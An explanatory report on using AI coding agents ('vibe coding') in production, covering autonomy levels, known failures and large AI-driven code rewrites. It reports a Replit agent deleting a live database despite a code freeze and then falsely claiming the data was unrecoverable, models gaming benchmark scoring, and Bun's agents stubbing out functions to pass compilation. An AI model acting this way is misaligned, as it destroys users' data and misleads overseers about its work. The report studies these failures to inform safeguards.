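# Vibe coding in production: which work to hand to AI and which safeguards it needs

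## What vibe coding is and what production use demands

Vibe coding is making software by describing it to an AI system in ordinary language, running the code the system returns without reading it, and keeping that code if it seems to work. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, coined the term in February 2025. Experienced programmers use it for experiments and small tools, and people who have never learned to program use it to build and publish whole applications.

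Few people object to vibe coding when the result stays on its maker's computer. People disagree about using it in production, the live system that real users and data depend on, as opposed to a prototype or test copy.

### The term and its boundary

In his post on X, Karpathy said he dictated requests to an AI code editor, accepted every change without looking at the diffs (the lines that a change adds and removes), and pasted error messages back in without comment. When the AI could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists". He admitted that the code grew beyond his usual understanding, and he thought the method was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

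A month later, Simon Willison (2025), a software engineer who writes a weblog about AI tools, was already complaining that people used the new term for any programming with AI help. He drew a distinction that researchers have since adopted. If a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes every line of a program, but a person then reviews, tests and understands all of it, Willison says that person has used the model as a "typing assistant" and has not vibe coded. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, he also said that in production work he would not save code to a project unless he could explain it to somebody else.

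The complaint had little effect. Collins Dictionary made vibe coding its Word of the Year for 2025, and by then the term covered almost any software development by conversation with an AI. Scholars now disagree on the definition. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) keeps Willison's boundary and defines a vibe coder as someone who checks results by running the code rather than reading it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses the broad definition, which includes professionals who inspect everything. Surveys add further definitions. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that nearly 72% of developers did not vibe code at work. The survey question defined vibe coding as generating entire applications from prompts, so a developer who accepted one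 unread function from an AI every day could truthfully have answered no.

In this report, "vibe coding" has only its narrow sense, which is the useful one for decisions about production because it identifies code that no person has read. Its professional counterpart is "agentic engineering", the term Willison uses in *What is agentic engineering?* for software development with coding agents. He expects the engineers who practise it to stay responsible for the quality of the result.

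### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it completes the task or gets stuck. Willison's *How coding agents work* divides it into an LLM and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. The model can only produce text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

Suppose the owner of a small business asks an agent to add a button to its appointment website for cancelling a booking up to 24 hours ahead. The harness sends the model this request together with a system prompt, a set of instructions that can run to hundreds of lines and includes a list of tools. It may also include a file of the project's coding rules. Most projects are too large for the model to read at once, so the agent has to find the relevant parts. The model replies with a line in a fixed format that names a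 tool, such as a file search. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next.

After a few such rounds, the conversation contains the booking files, and the model starts issuing edits. It then calls a tool that runs the project's tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as expected. One might fail because a cancelled appointment still blocks its time slot. The error message goes into the conversation, the model issues another edit, and the tests run again. When they pass, the agent reports that it has finished.

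Karpathy pasted error messages back into the AI himself. The harness now does this automatically, which is a large part of why agents can work for hours on their own. But this loop corrects only faults that produce an error. For example, if an app lets any customer cancel another customer's appointment and no test checks for this, the loop won't reveal the fault.

### From a finished edit to the live system

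In a professional team, the edit goes through several more steps before it reaches customers. The agent, or the engineer who directs it, opens a pull request, which is a set of changes submitted for checks and approval before it joins the main codebase. The pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of every proposed change on a separate server. Many teams add policy checks, rules that automatically block changes that break a stated requirement. For example, a policy check could reject any new database table that lacks rules on who may read it.

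Then a colleague reviews the change by reading the diff, asking questions, requesting corrections and finally approving or refusing it. This is usually when someone would notice that the cancellation code never checks whose booking it cancels. After approval, the team merges the change into the main codebase and releases it, often to a small share of users at first. Monitoring software then records errors, response times and unusual activity on the live system and alerts an engineer when something looks wrong, so that the team can restore the previous version.

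Each of these steps is a guardrail, meaning any limit or check that stops a bad change, catches it or makes it reversible. Vibe coding in the narrow sense skips reading the code, but people who have the other guardrails can still use them. Customers of app builders such as Bolt, Replit and Lovable often do not have them. These services generate a complete web application from a description and put it online, so a person can publish an application without a pull request or anyone else reviewing it.

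### Six levels of autonomy

How much each guardrail matters depends on what the agent may do on its own. Jha and colleagues classify these arrangements by the agent's authority and by what a person must still approve, borrowing from the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person still approves | What a mistake can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines in the open file | Every suggestion | The line in hand |
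| L1, guided generation | Writes fragments of code in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy each fragment into the project | That fragment |
| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes, shown as a diff | The project's code |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages, calls outside tools | Individual commands or risky steps | The developer's machine, the build server, connected services |
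| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes alone | The finished outcome, such as a pull request or an app | Shared infrastructure and production |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvement work unprompted | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions | Anything those policies allow |

Jha and colleagues stress two thresholds, L3 and L4. Up to L2, a bad suggestion has no effect until someone accepts it. An L3 agent can run a harmful command immediately. In July 2025, for example, a Replit agent deleted a database against explicit instructions. At L4, people stop approving each step and look only at the outcome, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone checks it. The levels describe how people work with an agent, so the same agent can operate at L2 in the morning and at L4 overnight.

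The scale measures how much an agent can do without permission, not how much of its code a person reads. Karpathy's method of February 2025 is at about L2, because his editor presented each set of changes for approval and he approved them all without reading them. An engineer can also let an agent work unattended at L4 and then read every line of its pull request. Anyone judging a release therefore needs to know both the agent's level and how much of its code a person read.

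### How widespread agents are

Coding agents have become ordinary tools. Between May and July 2026, 90% of professional developers used one at work at least weekly and 68% used one daily, according to *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 developers by JetBrains, which sells programming software. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. These figures come from Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, which draws on GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). They cover only agents that GitHub can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

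Neither figure measures vibe coding. Some of those developers read everything their agents write, and pull requests drafted by agents go through the same review and merge process as any others.

Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. In April 2026, Google put its share at 75% of new code, subject to engineers' approval, but the share across the industry has not been measured (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). This share doesn't measure quality or productivity. An agent that writes fifty lines where ten would do raises the share but makes the program worse. More code also means more to check. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found across 718 firms that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output, partly because reviews took longer.

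### What production adds to a prototype

Running a program shows how it behaves for the person running it, in the cases they think to try. This is nearly enough for a private tool, because the maker is the only user and the only person a bug can hurt.

A production app handles other people's data, and its owner may not notice when that data is exposed. The owner of the booking site can log in, cancel a test appointment, see it vanish and conclude that the button works. A version that lets any customer cancel or read any other customer's booking would look the same to the owner. Honest users may never notice the fault either, but attackers look for it by changing the number in a web address or sending input that no ordinary visitor would type. They also search published code for the secret keys that give one program access to another's paid services. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200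 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them, though the figure does not separate trivial flaws from serious ones.

Live systems also have to stay up. A booking system that crashes on a Saturday loses the day's customers, while a prototype only needs a restart. A live system will eventually face heavy traffic, a payment service that stops responding and an update halfway through a purchase, and a short trial on one laptop is unlikely to reproduce any of them. Costs can also get out of control. Willison recounted stories of people who vibe coded a feature that used a service with no billing limit and ran up thousands of dollars in charges.

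Production code also needs years of maintenance. Willison pointed out in March 2025 that most of a software engineer's work is changing existing systems, which requires understandable code. Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier, and a maker who never reads the code cannot tell how much of it has built up. This objection has weakened somewhat as agents have improved. In January 2026 Willison vibe coded an engine that runs WebAssembly, a compact program format, and left it alone for months. A newer model then extended it to cover almost the whole specification, in 42 saved changes and with little prompting. He still would not trust it and labels it an early test version. Agents may well be able to maintain code that nobody has read, but that does not show whether the code is safe to rely on.

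Often nobody deliberately decides to put a prototype into production. Willison warned early that a good enough prototype creates pressure to release it. The features that make it persuasive in a demonstration are those people can see when it runs.

### Whether someone must read every line

Willison long treated vibe coding and professional work as separate activities. He considered it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people, because doing so put their information at risk. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) reported with some dismay that the two activities had begun to merge in his own work. He no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production.

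His reason is that they have been reliable on routine jobs. If he asks for a web endpoint that runs a database query and returns the result in a standard format, with tests and documentation, he expects the agent to get it right, and it does. He compares this to using another team's service in a large company. An engineer who needs to resize images reads the service's documentation, tries it out and looks at its code only when something goes wrong.

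Willison acknowledges a weakness in the comparison: an agent, unlike the other team, has no reputation to lose and cannot answer for its work. Colleagues who don't read the image team's code can presumably rely on someone on that team to understand it, but there may be nobody who understands unread agent code. Willison also draws on 25 years of engineering experience to judge which endpoints are routine. Someone who cannot program can't make that judgment, so his experience doesn't justify their leaving agent code unread.

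The volume of code that AI produces makes it harder to review everything. Software working practices developed when programmers wrote a few hundred lines a day, and Willison asks what breaks when 200 lines become 2,000. In a September 2026 statement that Willison republished, Rick Brewster, author of the image editor Paint.NET, described shipping 180,000 lines by Anthropic's model Claude, most of them "vibe coded", because he could not review so much. He did supervise the work, and he caught faulty memory handling and some bad design decisions. The code also runs only when Paint.NET is used under WINE, a program for running Windows software on other systems, so most users never touch it. Peter Steinberger goes much further. Michels and colleagues describe how he runs about a hundred agents at once on one codebase without stopping to read their code, and add that he later joined OpenAI, which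 sells the agents he used.

Willison worries most about the normalization of deviance, a term from the study of accidents for the way people come to accept breaking a rule because nothing bad has happened yet. Every time unread code turns out fine, he is a little more likely to trust an agent at the wrong moment. Projects have also become harder to judge by how they look. A long history of changes, a careful introduction and a full set of tests used to suggest that someone had taken trouble over a project, but an agent can now produce all of them in half an hour. Willison now gives more weight to use, and prefers a tool that its maker has relied on daily for two weeks. That is a sensible test for everyday bugs, but two weeks without trouble show little about whether the tool could withstand an attack. The test also doesn't resolve his worry about habit, because repeated success is what leads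 people to trust code they haven't read.

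## What happened in known production failures

Arguments about AI-written code in production often cite five failures that happened between March 2025 and March 2026. Three happened to people who had vibe coded an app. The other two happened at Amazon and Anthropic, whose engineers use AI heavily, and AI's role in those is much harder to establish.

| Case | What went wrong | Mechanism | Guardrail most likely to have stopped it |
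|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichlead, March 2025 | Strangers used a paid app for free and exhausted its outside services | Missing access rules | Keys and payment checks kept on the server |
| Moltbook, January–February 2026 | Anyone could read and change the database | Missing access rules | A policy check for tables without access rules |
| Replit and Jason Lemkin, July 2025 | An agent deleted a live database | Excessive permissions | A production database closed to the agent |
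| Claude Code, March 2026 | Anthropic published its own source code | Configuration that nobody checked | Inspection of the finished package |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Customers could not place orders | Too little review for the blast radius | A second approval that engineers cannot skip |

The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, and it is firmer for some cases than for others.

### Missing access rules

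Leonel Acevedo, who had no technical background, used the AI code editor Cursor to build Enrichlead, a paid service for finding sales leads. In March 2025 he announced on X that it contained "zero hand written code". Attackers overran it within 48 hours, according to Michels and colleagues. Optify reports that they got around the subscription and used up the usage limits on the app's keys to outside services, and that random records began to appear in its database. Acevedo soon shut the app down.

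Indie Hackers' *Vibe coding has a security problem* describes two faults in Enrichlead. Its secret keys were in code that users could open. Its paywall apparently sent paid content to visitors' browsers and hid it with a styling instruction, which anyone who knew how to use the browser's developer tools could delete. If Acevedo tested the app as an ordinary customer, the paywall would have appeared to work.

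In the same article, Channing Allen gave readers a prompt for a stronger paywall, but admitted that this version was flimsy too, since it also ran entirely in the browser. A reader who cannot program could use the prompt, see a new paywall and still have the vulnerability. Keeping the keys and the payment check on the server would have fixed both faults. Allen also pointed out that attackers target any popular app, including those made by programmers. Publicity probably explains how quickly they attacked Enrichlead, but not why they succeeded.

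Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment, had a far larger exposure. Its founder claimed not to have written any of its code. On 31 January 2026, the cloud security company Wiz contacted the founder about a serious fault. Wiz's researchers had browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code it sends to every browser.

Exposing the key was harmless by itself, because Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database service that expects this key to be public. Supabase instead protects data with row-level security, database rules that decide which user may read or change each record. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could access everything. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a test query that should have returned nothing but returned the login credentials of the site's top agents.

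The database held 1.5 million of these credentials, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Only about 17,000 people owned all those agents, so the first figure makes the exposure sound larger than it was. The ability to change data was arguably worse than the leak. Wiz showed this was possible by editing a live post, and an attacker could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read. Wiz does not report that anyone did this, although a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw.

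There is little dispute about the facts, although Wiz sells security products and so has a commercial interest in reporting such faults. Moltbook's team fixed the fault with Wiz's help, in four rounds over a little more than three hours, because each fix covered only the tables and permissions that someone had already noticed. A policy check that lists every table without access rules would have found them all before launch.

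In April 2026 a researcher disclosed a similar fault in Lovable, one of the app builders. Anyone with a free account could read other users' older projects, including the source code and any secret keys in it. According to Borecraft (2026), the report had waited about 48 days in Lovable's bug-reporting programme, and the company first denied a breach and then partly backed down. Lovable's customers could not have fixed the fault, because the missing check was in Lovable's service.

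### Excessive permissions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app with Replit's agent. He had ordered a code freeze, which bars any changes to the live system. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data.

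SaaStr reported that the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the warnings were only text in a conversation, and nothing in the software around the model blocked commands to delete data. Lemkin also had not realized that the test and live versions of the app shared a database. A separate production database that the agent could not access would have prevented the loss, whatever commands the model produced.

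Replit announced this separation within days. It also improved its restore function and promised a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr objected that this mode would still not enforce a freeze.

People disagree about how serious the event was. The Stack, a technology news site, doubted that a hastily built trial project should be called "production", and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide explained how to undo database changes. Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the full sequence. He later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

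The agent's explanation that it "panicked" when queries came back empty is poor evidence. A model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer that may be false, and this one had already given a false answer about recovery. A log of its commands would be better evidence.

A smaller incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, led to a public dispute over the same mechanism. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage in December 2025. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. Amazon replied that the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and blamed "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. An agent can break only what its permissions let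 it reach, so both accounts can be true. The Stack noted that AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access.

Agents can also do damage when they have permission to spend money. In May 2026, three developers on the OpenClaw project used about a hundred agents to review every pull request, bug report and commit, and ran up a thirty-day OpenAI bill of $1,305,088.81. According to Michels and colleagues, the developers defended the bill as the deliberate cost of heavy automation, unlike the runaway charges in Willison's stories.

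### Configuration that nobody checked

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its coding agent, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The package contained a 59.8-megabyte source map, a file programmers use to trace errors in compressed code back to the original code. This one included all of the original code, about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed it.

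*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) traces the leak to a packaging rule that failed to exclude the source map, together with a known bug in Bun, the software that produced the map. The program's own code was correct, so tests could not have caught the leak. A scan of the project's saved files would also have missed it, because the build process created the map afterwards. To catch it, a person or an automatic check had to inspect the finished package just before release.

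Xie wrote a scanner that does this. It blocked a replica of the faulty release and gave the correct result for seven other small projects. Xie built all eight projects as well as the scanner, so the test shows that such a check is feasible but not how often it would work on real software. npm already has a command that lists a package's contents without publishing them, and a person who read that list carefully could have seen the file.

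Unlike Lemkin, Anthropic could not undo the harm it suffered from the leak. People used AI to rewrite the leaked code and published the rewritten versions within 48 hours. Michels and colleagues report that Anthropic's copyright notices covered direct copies but not these versions.

The evidence does not establish Xie's claim that the leak is a direct example of a vibe-coded product failing. Claude Code's development lead had said that the tool wrote all of his contributions to it, but we can't tell from this whether anyone read them. Xie also doesn't show that an AI wrote the packaging rule, and people sometimes forget to exclude files too.

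### Too little review for the blast radius

Amazon's online shop had four severe incidents in a single week in March 2026. On 2 March it showed customers wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March it lost 6.3 million orders. These figures come from internal documents that Business Insider reported and NDTV relayed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the 5 March outage lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts.

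An Amazon briefing note for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one faulty change or action could do widespread harm. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) adds that the contributing factors included new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

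Amazon published a denial, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting a user's error spread further than it should have. The incident was probably the 2 March outage, which the internal documents partly attributed to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant.

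This denial covers code written by AI but not advice given by it, and in both cases a model's mistake reaches production because nobody checked it. The case against AI also has gaps. According to a summary of Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, the internal documents listed several other causes, including bypassed authorization and weak safeguards in the systems that control the shop. The far larger outage, on 5 March, followed a change released without the formal documentation and approval process, and the reports do not connect that change to AI.

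Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure directly affects customers. Engineers had to record each change in a documentation and approval tool, have two people review it, and make sure it passed automatic checks against the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, said the aim was "controlled friction" in the most important parts of the shop.

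Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. This is consistent with the reset, which reportedly covered every change to the chosen systems, whether or not AI was involved. That scope seems right, because a faulty change to the checkout does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it.

An approval step that engineers could not skip would at least have put the 5 March change in front of a second person. Whether it would have prevented the 2 March outage is less certain, since a second engineer might have trusted the same advice. Amazon has not rejected AI tools since then. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced revised guidelines under which an engineer's results matter more than the tools used.

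### What the cases can show

Reading the code would have prevented only some of these failures. A competent reader would probably have spotted Enrichlead's exposed keys. At Moltbook, the reader would have had to notice that rules were missing. Lemkin could have read every line of his app and still lost the database, because a command the agent ran caused the damage. At Anthropic, the fault was in what the package included.

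These cases can't show how often unread code fails, because nobody knows how much of it runs without trouble. Successes seldom make the news unless a company advertises them. In November 2026, for example, Amazon released AWS Emulator, which imitates its cloud services on a developer's own computer. According to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026), thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of it. It belongs among the successes, although it is new and a fault in it would probably do less harm than one in a live shop. Some failures are missing from the record too. Acevedo drew attackers by boasting about his app, and Wiz looked at Moltbook because it was famous. An obscure app with the same faults might leak data for years without anyone reporting it.

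People retelling these failures also present disputed causes as facts. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes severe outages in both Amazon's shop and AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies that AI-written code was involved and that the March incidents affected AWS. Anyone who counts such entries will count the accusation as a finding. Michels and colleagues make a smaller mistake by citing misconfigured access controls as Amazon's explanation for the March outages. Amazon gave that explanation for the AWS incident in December.

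Conventional software also causes large outages, so the size of an outage is no sign that AI caused it. In December 2021, before coding agents were in use, an automated program inside AWS set off outages that affected Disney's theme parks, Netflix and ticket sales for Adele's concerts (Soper and Gillum, 2021, *Amazon says software problem was at root of huge Internet outage*).

A fair test would compare the failure rates of AI-assisted and other changes to equally sensitive systems. Amazon is well placed to make this comparison. According to the report from The Register quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon says it has no evidence "that incidents are more common with AI tools", but it has published no data that would let outsiders check.

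### Surveys of AI-caused outages

Surveys record how often managers believe AI coding tools are involved in production failures, not the measured rate. Undo, a company that sells debugging software, questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organization had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, though the headline presents this link as a cause.

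One might expect a figure like 81% even if AI made no difference to safety. Suppose AI is used in half of a company's changes, and those changes are as risky as the rest. If the company has three serious incidents in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The respondents also worked on complex, mission-critical systems, so their answers are a poor guide to small apps.

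Michels and colleagues cite a separate survey of more than 200 technology leaders for CloudBees, which sells tools for building and releasing software. In that survey, 81% reported an increase in production problems linked to AI-generated code, and 92% said they were confident that AI-generated code was ready for production. A company that moves from little AI-written code to a great deal will see more problems linked to it even if its total number of problems stays the same.

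## Which coding tasks can be handed over

Surveys of outages are little help to someone deciding what to give a coding agent tomorrow. Agents have translated a program of half a million lines with few known faults, and they have also built paywalls that any curious visitor could remove. How hard a job would be for a programmer is a poor guide to how an agent will do on it. Four questions are more useful:

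1. Is the requirement complete?
2. Can a machine check the result?
3. Does anything else depend on this code?
4. Can someone undo the change?

These questions are an unvalidated rule of thumb. The ones about requirements and checking draw on a research review by Michels and colleagues. The one about dependence draws on a talk by an Anthropic researcher, and the one about undoing draws on failures such as Replit's.

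### What each question is for

A requirement is complete when two people who have read it would accept and reject the same results. "Customers can cancel up to 24 hours ahead" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whose time zone applies or whether the freed slot goes back on sale. An agent often fills such gaps with a plausible guess without mentioning it.

Programmers use "verifiability" to mean how easily and reliably someone can check a task's result without reading the code. An automatic check can be a test, a comparison with a known right answer, or a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A person can also check a page by clicking through it, but an agent can run an automatic check hundreds of times and correct its work after each failure.

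The third question is whether the code is at the edge of the program or in its core. Code at the edge is a leaf node, meaning that no other part of the codebase depends on it. An example is a page that charts the week's bookings for the owner. The function that decides whether a time slot is free is in the core, because the calendar, reminders and invoices all rely on it.

If only code has changed, a team can undo the change in minutes by restoring the previous version. Restoring the code does not bring back deleted records, recall sent emails or make leaked source code secret again.

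A bad answer to one of these questions seldom rules out giving the task to an agent. If the requirement is incomplete, someone has to finish it first. If the result can't be checked automatically, a person has to check it, which reduces the time saved. Code that many other parts depend on needs stronger tests or a person to read it, and an irreversible step needs a backup and a trial run on a copy.

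### Why checking matters more than difficulty

Michels and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI coding by type of task and concluded that success depends on whether the result can be verified, not on how difficult the task is. When the agent can run a test suite, reproduce a crash or compile the code, it can find its own mistakes, and the same check limits the damage from a wrong answer. Without such a check, bad results tend to look fine, and auditing them properly takes a lot of work.

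They apply the same idea to old codebases, where years of special cases and unwritten agreements amount to a specification that nobody can run tests against. New software often has fewer of these hidden requirements, which may be why founders praise coding agents while maintainers of old systems complain about them.

Benchmark results fit this account. SWE-Bench and its successor, SWE-Bench Verified, measure how well a model repairs real faults reported on GitHub, using tests to grade each repair. The best scores rose from about 2% in October 2023 to 95% in June 2026. The problems were hard for programmers, but every repair could be checked automatically. Model developers can also train their models on tasks that a program can grade, which probably widens the gap in performance between checkable and uncheckable work.

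Still, Michels and colleagues infer the rule from a pattern across many studies, not from an experiment that varied verifiability while holding difficulty fixed. Checks can also pass wrong answers. Michels and colleagues cite an audit of the 30 leading agents on SWE-Bench in which about one in five "solved" repairs was wrong but passed weak tests. The evaluation group METR found that two 2025 models manipulated the scoring in more than 30% of runs instead of solving the problem. So the second question needs a follow-up about whether a wrong answer could pass.

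### A 22,000-line change at Anthropic

Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, made the best-known argument for leaving some production code unread. Claude once wrote all his code for two months while his hand was in a cast. In Anthropic's *Vibe coding in prod*, a recorded talk from 2025, he proposed that programmers "forget that the code exists, but not that the product exists".

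His reasoning starts from the length of the tasks that AI can do, which he put at about an hour at the time and said was doubling every seven months. A person can review an hour's work, but not a week's worth arriving every day. He compared this to the early days of compilers, when some programmers presumably still read the machine-level output before they learned to trust it. That comparison is a little generous to agents, which don't follow fixed rules as compilers do. His comparison with managers is better, because they also have to verify work without knowing how it was done. A product manager who can't read code uses the product instead, and a chief executive who isn't an accountant checks the few figures he or she understands.

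Schluntz made one exception, for technical debt, which he knew of no good way to measure without reading the code. He therefore advised people to vibe code leaf nodes, where debt does little harm because no other code depends on them, and to keep understanding the core.

His example was a change of 22,000 lines to the code Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. The change was "written heavily by Claude", and the team merged it into production. It took several precautions:

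- **Planning.** People put in "days of human work" on the requirements and on guiding Claude. Even for ordinary features, Schluntz often spends 15 or 20 minutes exploring the code with Claude and settling a plan before it writes anything.
- **Placement.** Most of the change was in leaf nodes that the team did not expect to alter soon.
- **Review.** People read the parts that others would later need to extend.
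- **Stress tests.** Stability was the biggest concern, so the team ran the system under load for long periods.
- **Checkable inputs and outputs.** The team designed the system so that a person could easily tell from what went in and what came out whether it was working correctly.

Schluntz said the team became "just as confident in this change as any other". He put the saving at a week of human time, and described work that now takes "one day of time instead of two weeks". These figures are rough and hard to reconcile with the days of planning.

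When asked afterwards how he had kept the code secure, he replied that the system was "something that's fully offline", so the team was very confident that no security problem could arise. Being offline is important for anyone copying the method, because keeping AI-written code in a leaf node limits the spread of technical debt but does not prevent a data leak. The owner's bookings chart is a leaf node, yet it exposes the whole customer list if its web address is open to everyone. Stress tests and output checks would not reveal that exposure.

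The Anthropic talk shows that an experienced team was willing to rely on such a change, and how it prepared. But the talk includes no count of faults found after the merge, and the speaker's employer sells the agent. Schluntz called it dangerous for people with no technical background to build a business this way, because they would not know which questions to ask. He also expected models to improve until people could trust them with code closer to the core, and within about a year one of his future colleagues had handed over an entire core.

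### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust.

The reason for the translation from Zig to Rust was memory management. A program has to release the memory it takes exactly once. If it never does, it gradually uses up the machine's memory, and if it does so too early, it may crash. Zig leaves this to the programmer, while Rust releases memory automatically and its compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimated that translating the code by hand would take three engineers who knew it about a year, with other improvements on hold, so he would never have started it.

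Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to turn Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide. Another group of agents traced how long each piece of data needs to stay in memory. Sumner then tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated the code, and at least two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

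None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which up to 64 copies of Claude worked through in parallel. The translation then had to pass Bun's own tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks on Linux. Sumner wrote the original program in Zig, but the tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first full run. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May 2026, eleven days after it began, once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none was being skipped. Claude's work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

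The agents needed supervision. Within two minutes of the first mass run, they were overwriting one another's work. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with stand-ins that did nothing. Sumner responded to both problems by changing the instructions. He also read much of the Rust alongside the original Zig, but nobody read all of it. The change added just over a million lines, or about 92,000 per day of the project.

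Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that the translation broke), all of which his team has fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one line checked an assumption but also added a file to the list that Bun's development server keeps up to date. Zig runs such a line in every build. The Rust version drops it from the release build to save time, so the file was not added in the copy that users received. In another case, a temporary number that nobody replaced lowered the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached that limit.

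The Rust version of Bun seems to be a real improvement over the Zig version. By July, it had fixed 128 bugs that the last Zig release still had. Prisma, a database company that had run into a memory leak in Bun, ran the same test on both versions. The Zig version's memory use kept growing until the system killed it, while the Rust version's levelled off at about 118 megabytes. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, which Willison confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy.

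The whole job took longer than eleven days. After the merge, the team ran eleven rounds of AI security review and set up continuous testing with random input. A stable release, Bun 1.4, came out that summer. Version 1.4.1, which Bun (2026) announced on 4 September, fixed another 202 issues, though the announcement does not distinguish faults introduced by the translation from older ones. Sumner also works for Anthropic and had early access to the model, Claude Fable 5.

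The Bun rewrite goes completely against Schluntz's advice about leaf nodes, since millions of programs depend on Bun. An unusually strong check made up for this. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating such a rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will go.

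### GitHub's slower route

GitHub took a more cautious approach to a similar job, translating its Copilot runtime, the harness behind its coding agent, from TypeScript into 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes this as a project that nobody could have afforded before agents.

Stephen Toub, a senior engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led most of the work. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), it took about three and a half months, roughly $120,000 in AI charges and about three weeks of his time. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

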